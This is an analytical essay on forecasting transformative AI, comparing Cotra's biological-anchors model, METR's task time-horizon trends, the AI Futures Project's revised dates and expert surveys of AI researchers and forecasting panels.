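Alexander returned to the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), drawing on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The comparison uses effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better methods. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

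Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close. Computation grew 3.6-fold a year, but she had assumed about 2.8-fold. She left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Her larger error was in algorithmic progress. She put it at about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI put it at 3.0-fold. This error accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor is a little under twelve orders of magnitude higher. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold, so the date moves from 2042 to 2032. Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress gives 13 years, and correcting only the figure for computation gives 18. These constant rates simplify Cotra's model, in which growth slowed after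 2025, which is partly why her median was later than 2042.

The faster rate may not last either, since it depends on budgets that keep growing. If spending stopped rising at the end of 2026, while chips kept improving 1.4-fold a year and methods 3-fold, the rest of the twelve orders of magnitude would take nearly eight years instead of under five.

### Where the low figure came from

Cotra wrote that, of her model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that classify images. They retrained six leading programs dating from 2012 to 2019, stopping each when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across all six, the computation required halved about every 16 months, equivalent to a 1.7-fold gain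 in efficiency each year.

She then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers would improve faster on image classification, a narrow problem with a clear score that they could work on directly, than on a general system that nobody had built. She also knew of an older study of six other fields in which the halving time ranged from 13 to 36 months. Her adjustment accounts for nearly a third of the error in algorithmic progress. The rest comes from the image classification study, whose rate of 1.7-fold a year is well below 3.0-fold.

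Alexander blames the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent rate of progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy tasks and hard ones. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the simple savings, while there was much more room to improve at the frontier. Cotra's concern about narrow benchmarks was reasonable, but it led her to adjust her estimate in the wrong direction.

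Researchers have since measured algorithmic progress in other ways. By 2023, as Hadshar notes, Epoch AI had published a halving time of nine months, or 2.5-fold progress a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The estimate uses a theoretical model and a relationship found within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both families, the logarithm of task length rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation, along about the same line.

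If computation grows 3.6-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 15 years with the image-classification rate, 12.5 with Epoch AI's 2022 figure and 11 with the newest estimate. The remaining disagreement therefore changes the forecast by only a year or two, provided that "algorithmic progress" means the same thing in each case, which it may not. Since about 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer on each question. This moves some of the computation from training to running, and a measure that compares results with training computation alone will count the gain as an improvement in methods. Better training data can have the same effect. A method that saves two-thirds of the computation on today's tasks also might not save the same share on a transformative one.

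### Davidson's revision

Cotra's calculation ends when someone can afford the training run. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds the effects AI might have on the economy before then. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the model combines the biological anchors with earlier economic models of automation.

Davidson asks how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can perform 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He chose 20% because a single success such as driverless cars might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. According to the summary that Coefficient Giving published, the time between the two levels is roughly the gap in effective compute divided by the average rate at which effective compute grows. That rate can rise during this period because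 AI that automates research speeds up work on chips and methods.

Alexander reports that this feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. When Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's, the model gave 2030. Correcting a few growth rates moved the date further than adding a theory of self-improving AI, which Alexander thinks has barely begun to have an effect.

### Yudkowsky and the argument from biology

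Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. He did not trust the anchors, because the amount of computation evolution used need not be a good guide to how much an engineer would need. He also expected some new approach to overturn the calculation, and thought nobody could model such a change as a steady fall in the computation required. Alexander compared this to the aeroplane, which no amount of effort would have produced in 1900 but which people knew how to build by 1920.

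Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report explicitly did not make. Cotra had not claimed that transformative AI would arrive by the route she costed, or that her dates for affordable computation were also dates for AI's arrival. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he conceded most of the specific weaknesses critics had pointed out but still found the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. For example, if even a rerun of evolution might become affordable this century, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is centuries away.

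This defence works better for the forecast's late dates than for its early ones. The model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as many forecasters now consider most likely. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median because either the existing approach would succeed quickly or people would be working hard enough to find another. Alexander thinks that argument has held up, even though he thinks no new paradigm has appeared.

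Some of his critics disagree about the paradigm. They regard the extra computation that models now use on each question as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because it let AI improve faster than the growth in training runs would suggest. Others reply that it brought a large one-time gain and soon becomes expensive, so training still matters most. The dispute is partly about what to count, because the effect is hard to separate from algorithmic progress.

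### How much depends on a few inputs

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model depended mostly on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. With enough growth, any target can be reached, and at 10.7-fold a year even the evolution anchor is less than 18 years from GPT-3. Alexander answers that every forecast makes assumptions, and that a calculation can still be informative if they hold. But Nostalgebraist had also remarked in passing that Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and he thought her mistake was that "she spent time on the wrong things".

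In a 2022 forecasting tournament, about 30 superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments, answered questions that happened to be close to several of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model and left its anchors unchanged. The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5, and spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, compared with her 2 to 2.5. The median forecast moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the slower growth in spending made the most difference.

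Those answers predicted the near future poorly. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but the actual figure had passed that by 2023. One team noted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data on chip prices. The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress, estimating a halving time of 1.6 years, although their question covered only image classification.

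Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra's model was overconfident. She spread her uncertainty about the training requirement over many orders of magnitude but used single values for the rates at which chips and algorithms improve. Alexander adds that a formal sensitivity analysis with ranges for those rates might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than Cotra had assumed.

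*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) also criticizes the use of single values but reaches the opposite conclusion about dates. It argues that hardware progress would probably slow, so the forecast should be later and more uncertain. Using ranges would have improved the forecast, but it would not have shown in 2022 whether the predicted dates were too early or too late.

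Epoch AI criticised the model because its many free variables allowed a very broad range of possible training requirements. The medians alone span thirteen orders of magnitude. An extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth but just under one year at 10.7-fold, so the anchors matter less than they seemed to in 2020.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders were far more sceptical in their 2023 paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They listed ten conditions, including the right algorithms, cheap and capable robots, a vast expansion of chip and power production, and no derailment by war or regulation. Multiplying the ten probabilities gave 0.4%. The least likely condition, at 16%, was that an AGI equivalent to one person would cost less than $25 an hour to run.

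The paper's list is a useful reminder that affordable training is only one requirement. Multiplying many probabilities gives a low result even when each step is likely, and ten steps at 80% each come to 11%. The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, and success on the early steps would make several later ones much easier. For instance, AI that learned faster than people could help to design robots and cheaper chips. The paper's standard is also stricter than many definitions of AGI, since a system that did only desk work would not meet it. Even so, assuming that an AGI will be affordable to run would raise the paper's estimate only to 2.5%, so somebody who expects AGI by 2030 must disagree with the paper about several steps.

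### Nearly right, or lucky?

Alexander is encouraged that Cotra correctly expected AI to improve mainly through more computation, and that fixing one or two growth rates gives a date many forecasters now find plausible. He also notes that the strangest anchors did little harm, since keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate, though he allows that this may have been luck.

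His critics find the last point damning. High and low anchors can cancel out even if both are meaningless, and a method that gives weight to nematodes offers little reason to trust its other guesses. They think the forecast was wrong, Yudkowsky's was better, and the report's length and equations made a weak guess look stronger than it was.

Both sides are judging the model before the event it predicts has happened. The 2030 date matches what people now expect, but they could be wrong too. The evidence since 2020 is mostly about how fast effective compute grew, and much less about how much of it a transformative system needs. The table shows how long it would take to get from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to each anchor's median at a constant growth rate.

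| Anchor | Years from 2020 at 3.6-fold | Years from 2020 at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| Short horizon | 14.4 | 7.8 |
| Genome | 18.8 | 10.2 |
| Medium horizon | 20.6 | 11.2 |
| Long horizon | 27.0 | 14.6 |
| Evolution | 32.4 | 17.5 |

At the faster rate, AI training compute passed the lifetime anchor's median around 2025, but economic growth is still far below 30% a year. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra doubted from the start. It doesn't rule the anchor out, because half of its probability lies above the median.

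Alexander believes the short-horizon anchor has already failed as well, because AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours and still fall short of AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, not the length of a task the finished model can do. She expected that some skills learned on short examples might carry over to longer work. Language models that learned largely by predicting the next word can now work for hours, which is, if anything, evidence that short examples can teach much of what long tasks require. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will reach the short-horizon median in about 2028.

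## Forecasting from what AI systems can do

Forecasters now rely less on comparisons with the brain and more on tests of AI systems. They measure what successive systems can do, fit a trend to the results and extend it to a level of ability that would matter, such as doing a software engineer's job. This avoids guessing how much computing a brain does or how long a training example must be. But the forecaster still has to choose the test and decide what score would indicate that level of ability.

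### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed scoring a model by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. AI systems usually finish the same tasks several times faster. METR's time horizon is unrelated to Cotra's horizon, which is the length of a training example.

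METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. To set the length of a task, it usually pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and people check suspicious ones for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

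chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

The forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for 80%. Those two points make k about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task. The curve averages over very different tasks. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

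METR's original analysis found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table gives the doubling times for both task sets.

| Models included | Original tasks | 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
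| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the drop in the doubling time from seven months to four or five therefore comes from the forecaster's choice to fit only recent models. The rest comes from the new tasks, which cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, making the line between them steeper. METR considers the new task set better but thinks its difficulty is distributed slightly differently.

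The fast recent trend could also be partly an illusion if some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so its successors' gains up to 30 minutes were the easier kind. Still, the pace seems to have held after that. Between February and November 2025, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling every 3.7 months. That comparison uses only two models, and METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

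### From a doubling time to a date

The calculation resembles the one for hardware:

months to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

If the best model has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, and AI could replace software engineers once its horizon reached a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 645-fold, or about 9.3 doublings. That would take 37 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 65 months if it doubles every seven.

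| Threshold | Doublings | Months, at 3 each | Months, at 4 each | Months, at 7 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.7 | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| One working year | 9.3 | 28 | 37 | 65 |
| Three working years | 10.9 | 33 | 44 | 76 |
| 100 working years | 16.0 | 48 | 64 | 112 |

Setting the threshold at three years instead of one adds six months to the forecast at the faster rate and eleven at the slower. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of four adds 28 months, so the doubling time matters more than the choice between one year and three. The threshold matters more if it could be anywhere from a month to a century, because that range shifts the forecast by 41 months even at the faster rate.

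The doubling time may also shrink as AI improves. One argument is that a worker who can manage a two-year project needs few new skills to manage a four-year one. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in 25 months and becomes infinite after 40. METR found that a steady exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date.

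Later data give some support for a faster pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model could raise the growth rate only once, so this finding doesn't settle which curve to extend.

### Software tests and ordinary work

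METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and the people it times are new to them. Most jobs, by contrast, depend on knowing the project and the people involved. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, although it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined. If horizons grow at a similar rate in all fields, a field where the horizon is ten times shorter would lag by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if each doubling takes four months. The lag could be much longer in fields where progress is slower.

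An AI system's measured performance also depends on how its work is graded. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too badly organised or documented for a project's maintainers to accept. METR found that AI performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole.

The longest tasks have been the hardest to measure. In January 2026, METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. By May, it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, it released a new set of measurements that added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that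 the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information, a technology news site.

The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

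Companies see a similar gap in their own work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and simpler to check. People disagree about how to interpret the difference. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's offices and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

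### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has used METR's trend more publicly than anyone else and has revised its dates several times. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The table shows how the median forecasts of two of its co-authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have changed. The rows are not strictly comparable because the milestone also changes.

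| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. The group's Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather have no human researchers than have the world's best ones but no AI.

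Even in April 2025, the AI 2027 group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but it was not their median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning one with about a one-in-five chance of happening that soon or sooner.

Progress during 2025 then fell behind the scenario. On one of its curves, the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of the year. A reader replying to tdo pointed out in August that GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes, so it would have had to double more than three times in under five months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they have since raised to 75%. When they did the grading, their medians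 had already moved to 2029 and beyond.

New measurements brought the dates forward again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses METR's enlarged task set and adds results for three new models, which stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the new models, and lowered his threshold for an Automated Coder from an 80% horizon of three years to one year. In the simple formula above, starting from 3.1 hours, his faster doubling time brings the date forward by 16 months and his lower threshold by another 6. His actual median moved about a year and a half earlier.

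By August, the group had begun to doubt that time horizons were the best guide. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

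months = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date, which the group found somewhat encouraging.

Uplift is easier to interpret, but nobody has measured it well. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in a survey. The formula gives 44 months for an uplift of 1.04 and 13 months for an uplift of 4. The forecasters remained unsure. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

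### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

Three months later, the whole group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. Lifland's median for even the easier coding milestone had been more than two years later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the group most.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not surprise them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public evidence. The main measure, an index that combines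 benchmark scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this guess in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a multiplier that high in November at under 4%.

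They responded partly by discarding every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. Extending the recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The February date deserves the least confidence because it comes from a small share of the simulated futures in a model that had just failed a test, and the group couldn't confidently explain why it had failed.

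Part of the surprise might also come from errors in METR's estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, progress would be 1.3 times as fast and AI would be responsible for 80% of the gain, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.24. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz didn't find METR's result surprising, and pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

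If METR's assessment is right, researchers are getting much more than twice as much done. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in which case labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

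Her answer depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour had an exponent of two-thirds instead of a half, the range of four to nine would become three to five. In the August formula, though, a present speed-up of tenfold instead of twofold would put an Automated Coder about five months away instead of 21.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that might slow further gains. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine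 it.

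## Asking experts for a date

A forecaster can ask AI experts when they expect AI to match human workers, instead of extrapolating a trend. News reports usually give the result as a single year, such as 2047, though perhaps no respondent named that year. Analysts calculate it by fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves.

### From answers to a curve

AI Impacts has polled AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it listed everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. In a pilot, it offered payment to about a thousand researchers and nothing to another thousand. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

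Each person saw a random selection of the questions. AI Impacts received 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence, which it defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

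Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the others estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points to get a probability for every year. They then averaged these curves year by year, and the average crossed 50% in 2047.

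### Where judgement enters

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these choices mattered. The gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it often can't match all three of a respondent's answers. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using curves that matched every answer exactly, however, hardly changed the overall result.

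The method of combining the curves matters more. If three people give chances of 5%, 10% and 90% for the same year, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. AI Impacts used the mean. Adamczewski preferred the median, though he had very low confidence that it was an improvement. Taking the mean of the years instead of the chances doesn't work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. When people estimated how long it would take to reach an even chance that machines could do every occupation, the mean answer was 784,000 years and the median was 70.

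Adamczewski also pooled the question about tasks with the one about occupations, giving them equal weight.

| Question | How the curves are combined | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His figure of 2110 for occupations differs slightly from the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. The pooled date of 2073 is later than 2047 mainly because it includes the question about occupations. Using the median instead of the mean has little effect on the 50% date for each question separately. It mostly narrows the range, because it gives less weight to people who assign very low probabilities even to distant years. As a result, the pooled curve reaches 80% before either of the other curves.

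Adamczewski advises against reporting only the year when the forecast probability reaches 50%. In his summary, experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. Even this does not show how widely they disagree. For 2048, a quarter of the experts put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

### Every task or every occupation

For the occupations question, 774 researchers estimated when machines could do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. Their average curve reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than the curve for tasks. Yet a machine that can do every task should be able to do every or nearly every job. The two groups were random samples of the same researchers, so differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain the gap. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in the 2022 survey.

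The gap is just as clear in the median answers before any curve-fitting, which Adamczewski tabulated.

| What the survey asked for | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

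Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences in the questions. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, people also had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

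The second difference seems the more promising explanation. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date, while someone asked about "every task" may picture ordinary ones. If so, the later date is the more careful answer to the question as written, because "every task" includes the hardest ones, and the earlier date is closer to a forecast for most tasks. People may also feel that a job involves more than its individual tasks.

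Researchers in the survey also estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they joined it, which gives a rough check on the forecasts. At that rate, the median time left was 19 years, close to the 24 years forecast for tasks and far from the 93 forecast for occupations. But these estimates cover separate areas of AI, so they too may leave out the hardest work.

Asking for a probability instead of a year also changes the forecast. People asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task typically said in 20 years. Those asked for probabilities typically gave 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. Curves fitted to the answers put the even chance at 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. AI Impacts combines the two, so its headline date depends partly on how many people are asked each version of the question.

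Readers mostly hear about the earlier of the two headline dates, the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations.

### A 13-year shift in one year

| Survey | Sample | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 for the tasks question | 2061 | 2136 |
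| 2022 | 738 in total | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 in total | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. In 2023, AI Impacts also widened its sample from two publication venues to six. That probably doesn't explain the 13-year shift, because 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at the original two venues, and their opinions closely matched those of the whole sample.

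More likely, researchers changed their minds. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and forecasters elsewhere moved their dates too. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for the first general AI system went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

Still, opinion changed less than the 13-year shift suggests. The 2023 curve for tasks rises from 50% to 80% over 63 years, less than half a percentage point a year on average. On such a flat curve, a modest rise in everyone's probabilities can bring the 50% date forward by a decade. The date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. For 32 narrower milestones that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the average shift was one year, and 11 moved later. The curve for occupations is even flatter, taking more than 700 years to rise from 50% to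 80%, which helps explain why its 50% date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier.

Expert estimates show no steady trend over a longer period. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. The median estimate was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. The AI Impacts date for tasks was still in that range after a decade of rapid progress.

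AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed those results as "coming soon".

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round held from 20 April to 11 May. For the panel, AGI meant a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

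The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

The year 2050 is therefore not the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To include that, multiply the two probabilities:

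chance by a given year = 0.8 × chance by that year if AGI arrives before 2100

This gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. For the unconditional chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% that experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so a straight line puts the unconditional median at about 2057. The calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers as if one person had given them all. The superforecasters' unconditional median must also be later than 2047, and how much later depends on how widely their dates are spread.

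### Who gets asked

In February 2026, two months before the panel round, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk and AI safety answered a similar question. Their median date for AGI was 2033, and the middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The panel, by comparison, gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive between 2039 and 2065, assuming it arrives this century.

| Respondents | Date of survey | Milestone | 50% chance by |
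|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Digest's respondents | November 2024 to January 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
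| Expert panel | April and May 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | About 2057 |

Different definitions explain some of the 24-year gap between the last two rows. The panel's AGI must outperform strong professionals in every desk job, while the summit's could leave nearly a tenth of roles to people. But the summit's definition also includes physical work, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. The choice of respondents probably matters more. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on AI safety and are more likely to attend such a summit than people who think it is distant.

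A similar selection effect probably influenced the AI Digest survey, which had 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the respondents' median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task as 2030, and calls their dates "fairly aggressive". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as roughly tracking the worldview of the AI 2027 scenario.

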